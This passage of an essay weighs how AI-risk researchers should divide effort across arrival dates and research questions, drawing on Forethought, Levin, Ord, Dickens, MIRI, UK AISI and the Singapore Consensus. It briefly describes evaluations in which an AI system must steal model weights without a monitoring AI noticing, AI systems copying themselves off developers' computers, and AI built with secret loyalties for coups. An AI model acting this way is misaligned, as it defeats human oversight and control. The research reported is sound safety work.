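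Greenblatt and Ord are also partly answering different questions. Greenblatt is advising most of the people who could do this work. Ord is more concerned with the field as a whole, and wants somebody working on each plausible period while individuals specialise. An experienced lobbyist could reasonably work on 2028 scenarios while somebody with a rare chance to build an institution works on 2038 scenarios.

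The argument for working on a neglected scenario gets weaker as more people act on it, so it would help to know how the field currently divides its time. Ord thinks people working on AI risk already hedge strongly against an early arrival and may even be betting on it, but he says it is hard to know. Another commenter on his essay disagreed, and complained that researchers working on problems other than alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend) almost never ask how anyone would solve them if timelines are short. A survey of what researchers are working on, and which arrival dates they are planning for, could settle much of this.

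### Preventing takeover and improving what follows

Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the counterargument that much of the work should go into making the future better, beyond preventing disaster, and that this work has more leverage if AI comes late. He doubts both claims but is very uncertain. Mia Taylor and MacAskill develop the argument in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They compare three cases, in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

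In the 2027 case, a leading American company probably builds the AI, governments have barely adapted, and progress afterwards is very fast. In the 2035 case, AI with roughly 2026 capabilities has had a decade to spread through the economy, and China has a substantial chance of being ahead. In the 2045 case, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and takeoff is probably slower.

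Taylor and MacAskill then separate two ways of doing good:

- The value of preventing takeover is the reduction in the chance of takeover, multiplied by how good the future would be without one.
- The value of improving the future is the increase in how good it would be without a takeover, multiplied by the chance of avoiding one.

Preventing a takeover is worth less if people would waste the future anyway, for example because a handful of them seize power. People who argue for short timelines usually leave this out and consider only how much risk they could remove. To compare the three cases, both authors estimated the value of a future without takeover, on a scale where 0 is an AI takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. Each multiplied four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly everything, that no other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered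 pandemic, ruins the future, that enough people with good values have power, and that those people reason well and bargain successfully with others.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The future is therefore worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 case as in the 2027 case on Taylor's figures, and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. Suppose the two cases are equally likely and a team could cut the chance of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case. On Taylor's figures, aiming at 2027 would be better only if the team could cut the chance by more than 1.29 points there. On MacAskill's, the cut would have to be more than 1.54 points. If the team could manage 1.4 points, 2027 would be the better target on Taylor's figures and 2035 on MacAskill's.

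The 2035 case comes out best largely because of who is likely to hold power. For 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate every rival), and a 22% chance of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of such a lead, and a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power if it gets one. The combined risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%. The risk is much the same in 2045, but nearly all of it comes from China. It is lower in 2035 because American institutions have had more time to prepare than in 2027, and China is less likely to be ahead than in 2045.

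A team may or may not be able to reduce the risk more in the 2027 case, depending on what it has to offer. Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well can do so, because there would be no time to train anyone else. Funders can do more if progress is slower, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. More time would let them build organisations or pay for large amounts of AI labour. The effective altruism movement, which supports much of this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and at that rate would have two to six times the resources after eight years. The note therefore considers timelines of 2 to 10 years, and recommends that direct work against takeover focus on the shorter ones and funding on the longer ones.

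Work on improving the future points to later dates because people are more likely to avoid a takeover if they have longer to prepare. The Metaculus estimates give an idea of the size of this effect. They imply a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe if AGI arrives before 2030, 72% in the 2030s and 84% between 2040 and 2059. The same improvement would then be worth about 1.4 times as much in the 2030s, and 1.7 times as much after 2040, as it would before 2030. (This is rough, since existential risk covers more than takeover.)

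It is harder to judge whether researchers could achieve the same improvement. By 2045, they will understand the problems better and there will probably be more researchers, but they may have far less influence. Many people who worry about AI risk now work at the leading companies or know people who do, and they would lose that advantage if governments took over AI development or it moved to China. Taylor and MacAskill can't tell which effect is larger, so they recommend 2045 only tentatively.

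### How much weight the estimates can bear

Both authors have very little confidence in these numbers. They call the piece a rough research note, and Taylor describes most of her own inputs as "illegible guesses". Before doing the exercise, they thought the future would probably be worth most if AI came late. Afterwards they said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have ranked the 2027 case first. They think the note's main contribution is the idea that the calculation should include the value of the future.

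The table also misstates the product of Taylor's four probabilities for 2045, which is about 0.157 rather than 0.14. Correcting this makes the 2035 case worth about 1.7 times as much as the 2045 case, instead of the 1.93 times given in the note, but doesn't change the order of the cases.

Taylor and MacAskill agree on which case is best even though Taylor's values are several times higher, which is mildly reassuring. Most of the gap comes from one input, the chance that people with good enough values have power. For 2027, Taylor puts it at 57% and MacAskill at 16%. But they wrote the note together and discussed the same considerations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be. A director shouldn't move anyone from one project to another because of the difference between 1.29 and 1.54, or even between either number and 1.

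### When the important decisions happen

The director's forecast discounts late work as if the arrival of transformative AI were a deadline. Levin proposes replacing the deadline with decision importance, the share of all consequential decisions about AI that falls in a given period. People have probably made some of these decisions already. They will make others just before or after AI becomes dangerous, and if they survive, they will still have to decide how to use AI.

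Weighting years by decision importance puts more weight on later years than a forecast of AI's abilities does. Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that AI research is fully automated by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. But in a conversation with Levin, he endorsed putting only about 15% of decision importance before 2029, with 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% later.

Levin then adjusts for leverage. He multiplies the figure for the period before 2029 by 3, those for the two middle periods by 1 and the one for everything after 2036 by 1/3, which gives 45, 25, 20 and 13.3. Dividing each by their total, 103.3, gives shares of about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. He calls the result the DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

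The multipliers have weak support. Levin took them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal Coefficient Giving survey, and says they may be totally wrong. He finds the arguments for larger ratios about as good as the arguments for smaller ones. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation with milder, illustrative multipliers.

| Period | Decision importance | Levin's multiplier | Share | Milder multiplier | Share |
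|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 1.5 | 24% |
| 2029–32 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 1 | 27% |
| 2033–36 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 1 | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | 2/3 | 28% |

With the milder multipliers, the period after 2036 goes from the smallest share to the largest, and the share for the years before 2029 falls by almost half. Neither set of multipliers is obviously more reasonable. An institute that uses this method to justify putting 44% of its effort into the next two years is relying mostly on the choice of 3 as a multiplier.

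Some decisions depend less on the exact multipliers than the shares do. Levin gives the example of someone who could take a master's degree in public policy in 2027 and 2028, and would then be 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. Without any adjustment for leverage, the degree is slightly better, since taking it scores 1.4 × 45 = 63 and skipping it scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. Skipping it scores higher with Levin's multipliers, by 90 to 63, and with the milder ones, by 67.5 to 63. The degree is better only if the multiplier for the years before 2029 is below 1.2, so this person doesn't need to know whether the right multiplier is 1.5 or 3.

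The method also mixes Greenblatt's shares, which refer to when people make decisions, with Levin's multipliers, which refer to when AI arrives. If transformative AI comes in 2035, lawmakers might make some of the important decisions about it in 2028. Work on those decisions would be neglected, as Levin assumes, but the danger would be less immediate and the companies involved harder to predict, so a multiplier of 3 is probably too high.

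### What this means for the example institute

If the institute exists to prevent AI takeover, and its six policy writers already know the subject and the people who make decisions, they should favour early scenarios and aim mostly at transformative AI that arrives between 2028 and the early 2030s. An arrival in 2027 is probably too soon for most of their work. When Taylor and MacAskill wrote in January 2026, a 2027 arrival was up to two years away, but a nine-month paper started in January 2027 won't come out until the autumn. Policy writers who are new to AI have less of an advantage in early scenarios and might do better to prepare for the mid-2030s.

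The six doctoral students face a longer version of Levin's choice. Suppose, pessimistically, that they do nothing useful before they finish in late 2032, and that the doctorate makes them permanently more effective. If we weight the years only by Greenblatt's decision importance, 60% of what matters comes after they finish, so the doctorate has to make them about 1.7 times as effective to be worthwhile. With the milder multipliers it has to make them 2 times as effective, and with Levin's, 3.1 times. A doctorate might do that for someone who could not otherwise do technical research at all, but it probably wouldn't for a capable policy analyst.

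If the mission is to improve the future after people avoid a takeover, the eight researchers on long studies are better placed. Their work comes out in 2033, early enough for the 2035 and 2045 cases, and Forethought tentatively favours the 2045 case. The topic can reverse this advice, though. Taylor thinks a coup in a dominant United States is about three times as likely in the 2027 case as in the 2045 case, so a team working to prevent AI-assisted coups has good reason to aim early even if it shares this mission.

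An institute that took Ord's view would change less. It would keep a long study that might do several times as much good as a policy paper, and would check that another institute was covering the early scenarios. On Greenblatt's view, the director should ask the same eight people what they could finish by 2029, and keep a slow project only if its advantage is large enough to outweigh the chance, on his forecast, that it will finish too late. Both views would probably lead her to drop a long study that is only slightly better than a paper she could publish this year.

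## Sorting questions into those needed now and those that can wait

After choosing which scenarios to prepare for, the director still has to choose which questions to research. Some are deferrable, meaning they can wait until AI makes research far easier, because nobody has to act on the answers before then. Deferrable questions are often hard to identify, and people who agree about timelines still disagree about how much work such questions deserve in the meantime.

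### Ord's reasons for working later or earlier

In a 2014 paper published by the Global Priorities Project, Ord gives nearsightedness as a reason for waiting and illustrates it with work on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. Suppose a researcher spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that she chose an unimportant part of the problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but Ord thinks she exposed herself to bad luck she could have avoided by doing the work later.

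Ord's reasons for starting early were course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth. Early course setting helps because a field that is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists loses less if it discovers this sooner. Self-improvement includes gaining political influence and making an organisation less likely to collapse. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could well lead to a hundred hours of later labour, though very fast growth might change a movement's values or make it fall apart.

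Nearsightedness is less of a problem for money, influence and supporters, because people can direct them at whatever turns out to matter. Ord also allowed for some early research on specific risks, which might show whether a risk is credible, persuade academics to take the subject seriously or keep donors interested. He thought this research was worth doing early much more for these effects on the field than for its answers.

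Better tools were only one of Ord's reasons for waiting, and he was mainly comparing human work in different decades. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Cotton-Barratt made the same comparison but favoured early work more than Ord did. He argued that, other things equal, people should prioritise work on risks that might come early, because extra work has diminishing returns and more people will be working on the later risks by the time they arrive. Eleven years later he applied similar reasoning to AI labour, which could grow far faster than any movement of people.

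### The case for leaving questions to AI

*Which questions can't we punt?* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and a co-author, 2026) argues that AI strategy has more open questions than researchers have time for, so they should concentrate on decisions that people will face early, before research capacity has grown about a hundredfold. It also points out that nobody knows in what order AI will gain its abilities. If AI becomes good at strategy relatively late, people may have to get through a great deal of upheaval without its help.

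The essay groups the questions it treats as timely into five clusters. The first is about understanding the early period, such as which technologies AI will speed up first and which institutions will still matter. The second is about preparing for that period's dangers. For example, most arguments about power-seeking AI and AI-assisted coups assume very advanced systems, so it is unclear how much risk there is before those exist. The third is about identifying, a little further ahead, choices that will be hard to reverse and signs that a society is on a good path. The fourth is about what people can influence now, including which kinds of work they automate first. The fifth is about basic concepts, such as what sort of thing an AI system is.

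Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar suggest looking ahead only to the point when the world economy has grown a hundredfold, and doubt that anyone can reach trustworthy conclusions by starting from the very distant future and reasoning backwards.

For issues that belong mainly to later stages, they argue that a researcher should assume a question can wait unless there is a specific reason to think it can't. The importance of the area as a whole is not such a reason. They apply this test to seven areas and find some work in each that may be worth doing early.

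| Area | What they would mostly postpone | What may be worth doing early |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI systems |
| AI safety | Plans that drop superintelligence into a world much like today's | Misalignment in earlier systems, better concepts |
| Coups | Defences against coups that only very strong AI makes possible | Nearer-term coups, coalitions against later ones |
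| Space | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | Concepts and a little scoping |
| Deals with AI systems | Which goals would make a misaligned AI system accept a deal | Whether AI systems able to make deals will arrive before people need the deals |
| AI welfare | Exactly how companies should respond to AI systems' reports about themselves | Precautions, and trends that will be hard to reverse |
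| Acausal trade (cooperation between agents who can't communicate but can predict each other) | Most detailed arguments | Conceptual foundations, cases that might matter early |

Even for a question that can wait, they recommend a low-effort first attempt at an answer, partly in case they are wrong about which questions can wait. The director could adopt this rule immediately, but it is harder to decide how much effort a first attempt should take and which of her candidate questions need much more.

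### A test for each question

The director can ask five things about each candidate:

- Who will act on the answer, and when? If she can't name anybody who might decide something differently, the question can probably wait.
- Will AI be able to do the research before then, and will the people who need the research have access to that AI?
- Does any part of the work take time that AI can't shorten?
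- Would work done now improve what AI systems do later?
- Could people reverse the decision if they got it wrong?

She can then put her answers into a rough formula:

Value now = stakes × [p + (1 − p) × r]

The stakes are the good that a year of work on the question would do if AI didn't overtake it. They should reflect both how much the subject matters and how likely the work is to make progress. They should be lower if the decision is easy to reverse, because people could correct a mistake once they have AI help, and it would do harm only until then. The chance that somebody needs the answer before the uplift comes is p. If the uplift comes first, the work keeps a fraction r of its value, which is higher if early work improves what AI does later.

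The starting point for p is Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar's guess that the uplift is about 5 years away. The director treats their range of 1.5 to 15 years as an 80% interval, which is her own interpretation, and assumes a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a median of 5 years.

| Years until people must act (illustrative) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
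| Chance that the uplift comes too late | 96% | 85% | 71% | 50% | 30% | 22% |

If the work includes a delay that AI can't remove, the relevant date is the last one on which the work could start. One reader of *Which questions can't we punt?* pointed out that its argument suits strategy, which is almost entirely thinking, but that preparations such as monitoring for new diseases or building a coalition involve delays. Suppose a country will need a disease-monitoring network in eight years and the network takes five years to build. Officials must then choose the design within three years, and p is 71% instead of 30%.

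The table is less useful for decisions that people will face because of AI. If AI advances quickly, the uplift will come sooner, but governments will also have to decide sooner, for example, whether AI systems may run their ministries. For such decisions, the director has to judge whether the uplift or the decision is likely to come first, which may be easier than dating either. If she moved up her forecast for the uplift but not for the decision, she would conclude too readily that the question could wait.

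### How much early work survives

In an invented example, question A has stakes of 1 and an 80% chance that people need the answer before the uplift, while question B has stakes of 10 but only a 5% chance. If r is 0.01, A is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.80 and B is worth 10 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.60, so A comes first. If r is 0.1, A is worth 0.82 and B is worth 10 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 1.45, so B comes first. The two are worth the same when r is about 0.03.

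So if people agree about the stakes and about p, any remaining disagreement depends mainly on r. The value of r hardly affects A, since people will probably need that answer early anyway. But AI overtakes the work on B in 95% of cases, and most of B's value may depend on what is left of that work afterwards.

The value of r depends partly on how quickly the returns to research diminish. Ord assumes logarithmic returns, so every doubling of the total work on a question adds the same amount of value. If AI multiplies the total by 100, an extra hour of work is then worth a hundredth of what it was, and r is 0.01. If value instead rises with the square root of the total work, the extra hour is worth a tenth of what it was, and r is 0.1. Both curves seem believable for strategy research, but they rank A and B in opposite orders, and I don't know of any measurement that would show which curve is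 right.

Research can also have benefits that later AI reports won't supply. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* describes AI systems that produce scenario plans on demand. A reader with experience of scenario planning replied that the main value often comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future together. If an institute waits until 2030 to work through possible AI emergencies with officials, instead of doing so in 2027, AI systems may write much better scenarios, but the officials will have gone without the practice in between. This raises r for research that an institute does jointly with the people who will use it, but raises it little for a paper that researchers write alone.

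Small changes in p matter too when the stakes are high. With r at 0.01, B overtakes A if its p rises from 5% to just over 7%. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within two percentage points, so the director shouldn't drop a question like B because it scores 0.60 and A scores 0.80.

### Doubts that the uplift will come in time

Ord, the commenter who proposed discounting a postponable question by the chance that AI will overtake work on it, doubted that this chance is often above 90%. If he is right, p is seldom below 0.1. B is then worth at least 10 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 1.09, which is more than A even at the lower value of r.

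Cotton-Barratt disagreed in his reply to Ord's comment. He suggested that people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy by the time anybody went to the moon. He accepted that people don't always do useful things as soon as they can, but thought that once something useful becomes very easy, it can be more than 90% likely that somebody will do it. He also expected demand for AI tools that help with strategy to be strong enough for people to build them before the most radical changes arrive.

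The comparison with space works well for questions whose deadlines are far away. It is less convincing for questions that a fast takeoff would raise, because the first AI systems that could answer them might arrive only months before the decisions must be made. An institute outside the leading companies would also have to get access to those systems, which was one of Ord's worries. A p below 0.1 seems fine for the ownership of distant galaxies but overconfident for a question that officials must settle during a takeoff.

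Ord also applied his discount to the field as a whole. If returns are logarithmic, the total work on each question should be proportional to its value. A question that AI has a 50% chance of overtaking should therefore get half as much work as an equally important one that people will certainly need, and a question with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much. If A and B were the only two questions, the field would split its effort 57 to 43 in favour of A when r is 0.01, and 36 to 64 when r is 0.1. This shift is much smaller than the switch in their ranking suggests. A single institute can still specialise, preferably in whichever question is furthest below its proper share. Ord's approach would give late-stage questions noticeably more work than a quick first attempt.

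Cotton-Barratt agreed with the arithmetic, but would rather focus on scenarios where help from AI comes late. He thinks these go worse on average, but isn't sure whether that gives people more or less leverage over them. An institute might also be able to make the help arrive sooner, for instance by working out how AI systems can do strategy research well. Ord agreed that this could be important.

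### Unfinished work as a guide for AI

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that slow research can be worth doing even for people who are certain that timelines are short. Humans will be able to hand a research agenda to AI systems even if it is hopelessly incomplete. Without an agenda, people would have to rely more on the AI systems' own judgement about what to study. On this view, a theory of alignment that humans would need decades to finish can be worth starting now, because AI systems may continue the work.

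A reader of *Which questions can't we punt?* made a similar point by comparing using AI to hiring. It is easier to hire for a job you know how to do well, and researchers who have tried to answer a question will be better at telling whether an AI system has answered it.

One critic of Nesov accepted that half a paper is better than nothing, but thought that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful. Deep theory also takes time away from testing current AI systems and from policy work. If the uplift were certain to come first, a tenfold loss would correspond to an r of about 0.1, which was high enough for B to beat A.

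The value of r probably falls as work on a question continues, though both sides treat it as constant. Much of what would help an AI system later is a clear statement of the problem, a list of approaches that failed, and some idea of what a good answer would look like. Researchers might produce most of this in a month or two, after which more work mainly duplicates what AI will do anyway. Suppose r is 0.3 for the first month on question B and 0.01 after that. The first month is worth 10 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 3.35 on a yearly scale, four times as much as work on A, and the second is worth 0.60, which is less than A. The director would then spend a month on B, write down the results and move on to A. This supports the brief first attempt that Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar recommend, and is a better reason for it than the chance of being wrong about p.

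New concepts may keep their value longer than other early work. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar think AI might be able to do strategy research with existing concepts before it can invent better ones. If so, a clearer way of thinking about checks on power could improve much of the work AI does later. But the reader who compared AI to hiring was sceptical of this kind of foundational research because it is slow and hard to evaluate. An institute that takes it on should have somebody in mind who would use the concept, and try it on a real question early.

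### If research is too slow in any case

Michael Dickens objects for a different reason. He thinks humans won't answer some of the most important questions in time even if they start now. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* lists eight existential problems that would remain if researchers solved alignment, including misuse, AI welfare, permanent mass unemployment, moral error and gradual disempowerment (a slow loss of human influence as AI takes over more of society). People have made very little progress on similar philosophical problems in 300 years, so he doesn't expect much in the next ten. Most research also addresses only one of the problems, and he thinks failing at any one of them could be catastrophic.

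If, for illustration, humanity had an independent 50% chance of solving each of the eight problems, it would have about a 0.4% chance of solving them all. Research that completely solved one problem would only double this to 0.8%, while work that raised the chance for every problem from 50% to 60% would bring it to 1.7%. The true chances are surely not independent, and failing at one problem may not ruin everything, but the comparison favours work that helps with many problems at once.

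Dickens considers four kinds of work. The first is research into which approach to take. He thinks this stops being useful fairly soon because people eventually have to choose an approach.

He then considers a pause in frontier AI development. AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment, but they mostly ignore the other problems, which strengthens the case for a pause. But most people don't care much about the welfare of AI systems or wild animals, so they might not use the extra time to work on either, and an aligned superintelligence might do better than they would.

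Another option is to build human-level AI, use it to work on the hard questions, and pause before superintelligence. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar hope for something close to this, but they don't rely on a pause. Dickens argues that AI will be worse at philosophy than at AI research, so by default an intelligence explosion will come before the philosophical answers. I think this is the most serious objection to postponing philosophical questions. It means the director should use a later uplift date, and therefore a higher p, for moral philosophy than for policy analysis.

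Finally, researchers could try to steer superintelligence towards solving philosophy itself. Dickens knows of nobody who works on this full-time, and AI companies would have to adopt whatever the researchers came up with. Training would also be difficult, because people are poor judges of the best philosophy. Experts can tell that Kant is better than an undergraduate, but may not know whether he is better than Hume. And an AI system that knew the right answer might not act on it. Dickens notes that almost all moral philosophers think factory farming is wrong, yet it continues.

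Dickens concludes that a pause is the best of these options, although he doubts that people can achieve one or that it would be enough. One commenter replied that most of the problems on his list are governance questions and look solvable. Another thought that a superintelligence with good enough values would probably solve the rest by itself. Dickens answered that people use "alignment" both for AI that works out what is ethical and does it, and for AI that does what people want, and that almost everyone works on the second.

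Dickens's argument is much stronger for moral error than for misuse or mass unemployment, where a country can gain a lot from a better policy without settling any deep question. It also sets a very high bar, since research can be worth doing even if it only makes a disaster somewhat less likely. But he is right that a research agenda should explain why work on its questions would make a difference in the time available. In the formula, this belongs in the stakes, which are close to zero if a year of human work would get nowhere, even if people need the answer tomorrow.

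### Six questions for the example institute

The director has six candidate questions. She has guessed the stakes of each on a scale where a year spent recording how offices work is worth 1.

| Question (all numbers illustrative) | Who must act | Stakes | p | Value if r = 0.01 | Value if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How could countries verify a pause in AI development? | Treaty negotiators | 3 | 0.7 | 2.11 | 2.19 |
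| What should regulators require before a company automates its AI research? | Regulators | 2 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| Which checks on power fail when AI does officials' work? | Legislators | 3 | 0.5 | 1.52 | 1.65 |
| How do offices work before AI changes them? | Researchers who can still observe them | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| How should companies respond if AI systems report suffering? | AI companies | 4 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
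| Who should own resources in space? | Nobody for a long time | 10 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 1.27 |

She took the first three values of p from her distribution for the uplift. Regulators may have to decide within about 18 months, so p is 0.9. Legislators might have about five years, so p is 0.5. She assumes that negotiators will also need a verification method in about five years, but that testing it with inspectors will take two years. Testing therefore has to start within three years, which gives a p of 0.7. For the questions about suffering and space, she judged whether the decision or the uplift would come first.

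The regulators' question suits her six policy writers. They take nine months to write a paper, which leaves regulators time to read it before they decide. AI that arrives in 2030 would come too late to help. Verifying a pause scores slightly higher, and if countries ever agreed to a pause, it would help with several of Dickens's problems at once. But she isn't sure her staff have the technical knowledge, and if they don't, the stakes should be lower.

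The question about checks on power depends most on when the uplift comes. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar think that society has to repair checks before seeing which ones stop working, and a group that has taken power may be very hard to remove. But if the director responds to the November 2026 forecasts by moving the median date for the uplift from five years away to three, and doesn't change the legislators' deadline, the question's p falls to 0.29 and its value to about 0.9, below that of the office records. She shouldn't accept this result without checking the deadline, because faster AI would also enter government sooner.

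The p of 1 for the office records applies only to collecting them. AI systems can analyse interviews and diaries later, probably better and certainly more cheaply, if the researchers have participants' permission and have stored everything in a usable form. The director can therefore keep the fieldwork from one of her long studies and postpone most of the analysis, which might cut four years of work to one or two.

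The question about suffering also divides into parts. Companies can probably wait for a detailed procedure for handling an AI system's reports about itself. But the reader who compared AI to hiring thinks the best reason to work on AI welfare now is to prevent bad norms from becoming permanent, or to establish good ones that cost little. This work on norms has a p higher than 0.15. A short policy paper on cheap precautions could be worth writing in 2027, but a four-year study of machine suffering would not be worth doing then.

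Ownership of resources in space ranks last if r is 0.01 and fourth, just above the office records, if r is 0.1. One researcher could spend a month on it and write down the main options, the arguments that seem weak, and what might make the question urgent, such as a treaty negotiation that starts much earlier than expected. After that month, the lower value of r is probably closer to the truth, and the question can wait.

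## Choosing subject areas for an institute focused on AI

So far the director has compared only six questions. Organisations that expect AI to be dangerous or transformative have published much longer lists of research subjects, which she can use to find what she has missed. She shouldn't simply copy one, because every list reflects what its authors believe about AI and what they are good at.

### Building the means to halt AI

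The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, began with technical research on alignment and turned towards policy and public communication from mid-2023. Its Technical Governance Team wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which lists about 400 research questions. The team thinks that AI smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s, that making it safe may take decades, and that losing control of it would probably mean human extinction. If all three beliefs are right, alignment research is unlikely to finish in time, and the most useful research is whatever helps countries to stop AI development until that research is done.

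The team sorts its questions by four scenarios and rates the dangers of each. Lock-in here means that a harmful regime or harmful values become permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop AI development, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project: the US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
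| Light-Touch: companies develop AI with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage: countries hold back each other's AI by threatening to sabotage it | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the team's own judgements of how dangerous each scenario would be if it happened. A director could agree with all of them and still work on a scenario other than a halt, because a halt seems so unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that a halt would cut the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 10%, and that her research could raise the chance of a halt by 0.1 percentage points. That would lower the overall risk by 0.04 points. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance of a US National Project, and that her research could lower the risk in that scenario by 0.2 points. That would lower the overall risk by 0.06 points.

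The team accepts that there isn't enough political will for a halt now. It mainly asks for an Off Switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere if countries later decide to. People who doubt that AI will escape control might still want this as a defence against terrorists. The team distinguishes three kinds of halt: an emergency response (for example, to an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's computers), a pause of months or years, and a moratorium that might last decades. The team's questions include how much computing power frontier AI will need, how governments can monitor the data centres they know about, and what else they could control besides chips and security.

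Partial precedents include the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting substances. But the team concedes that the technologies in such cases often had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful before anyone has to stop.

### Preparing for many problems at once

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against the view that everything depends on alignment because people will either fail to align AI and lose everything, or succeed and let AI solve their other problems. They presented the paper as the high-level agenda for Forethought. The director has already used Forethought's work on timelines and on questions that can be postponed.

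Their agenda follows from a belief that AI could bring a century of technological progress in ten years. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year and AI research effort by a factor of at least 25. They expect AI to match human researchers collectively within 20 years, and possibly within ten. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort then grows fivefold every year, or about ten million times in a decade. In their simple model, a century of progress in a decade would take roughly a thousandfold increase in research effort. They raise this to ten thousandfold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which would still require growth of only about 2.5 times a year. This allowance for experiments is probably the weakest part of the argument, because even a very large increase in thinking may add little if laboratory work limits progress in most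 important fields.

If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the speed of change, governments will have to make many important decisions in quick succession. They imagine the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They therefore want people to prepare institutions for new weapons, seizures of power, AI systems that may deserve rights, and competition for resources in space. Aligned superintelligence could help with some of this, but some problems will arrive before it does, and some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only while nobody knows who will have it.

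MacAskill and Moorhouse consider AI takeover a serious risk and think it gets much less attention than it should. Their paper still says little about it because other people have covered it well.

*How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* lists Forethought's current questions: which technologies AI will produce first, how companies and governments can avoid extreme concentrations of power, which useful applications of AI to speed up, and how to reach a very good future. One of Forethought's featured reports, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how a small group could use AI to stage a coup. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. People who run AI projects could build secret loyalties into their systems. Officials could keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

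Forethought's writers don't all agree on what to work on first. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend an early start on property rights in space, while Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar, who have both written for Forethought, would now postpone most of that work. Forethought began in mid-2024 as a small team with two donors and enough money until about March 2026. Its *Follow our research* lists new podcast episodes up to September 2026, so the programme has continued past its first funding.

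### Making AI systems safer

Governments have mostly started with existing AI systems. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and put more emphasis on national security, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). According to *Our Research Agenda*, which AISI published that May, the institute looks for risks that the most advanced AI makes worse and that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. It also prefers solutions that a government-backed organisation can deliver best.

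The resulting list covers cyberattacks, dangerous science, crime, AI systems that escape human control, disruption to society, and manipulation of people. Much of the work is testing. For example, researchers broke the ability to spread copies of itself across the internet into parts and wrote 50 tasks to find out whether an AI system could do it. In one task, the system has to steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI system noticing.

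The institute can do all this without knowing when transformative AI will arrive, because it tests each new system as it comes. But this work assumes that governments will act on the results. The AI Security Institute's 2026 job advert *Misuse Red Team* calls governments critical for advanced AI going well.

The main international list of priorities is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a meeting in May 2026 and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The 2025 edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, came from a similar meeting a year earlier, with participants from 11 countries. It had three main areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition adds societal resilience, which means preparing society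 for the failures and misuse that the other three do not prevent.

Bengio and colleagues made this change because misuse incidents had increased and prevention had proved insufficient. They estimate that models whose weights anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January 2027, a downloadable model might have it between April 2027 and January 2028. Users can remove a downloadable model's safeguards fairly easily. Safeguards on the closed model would give defenders some time, which they would have to use to fix software or screen orders for synthetic DNA.

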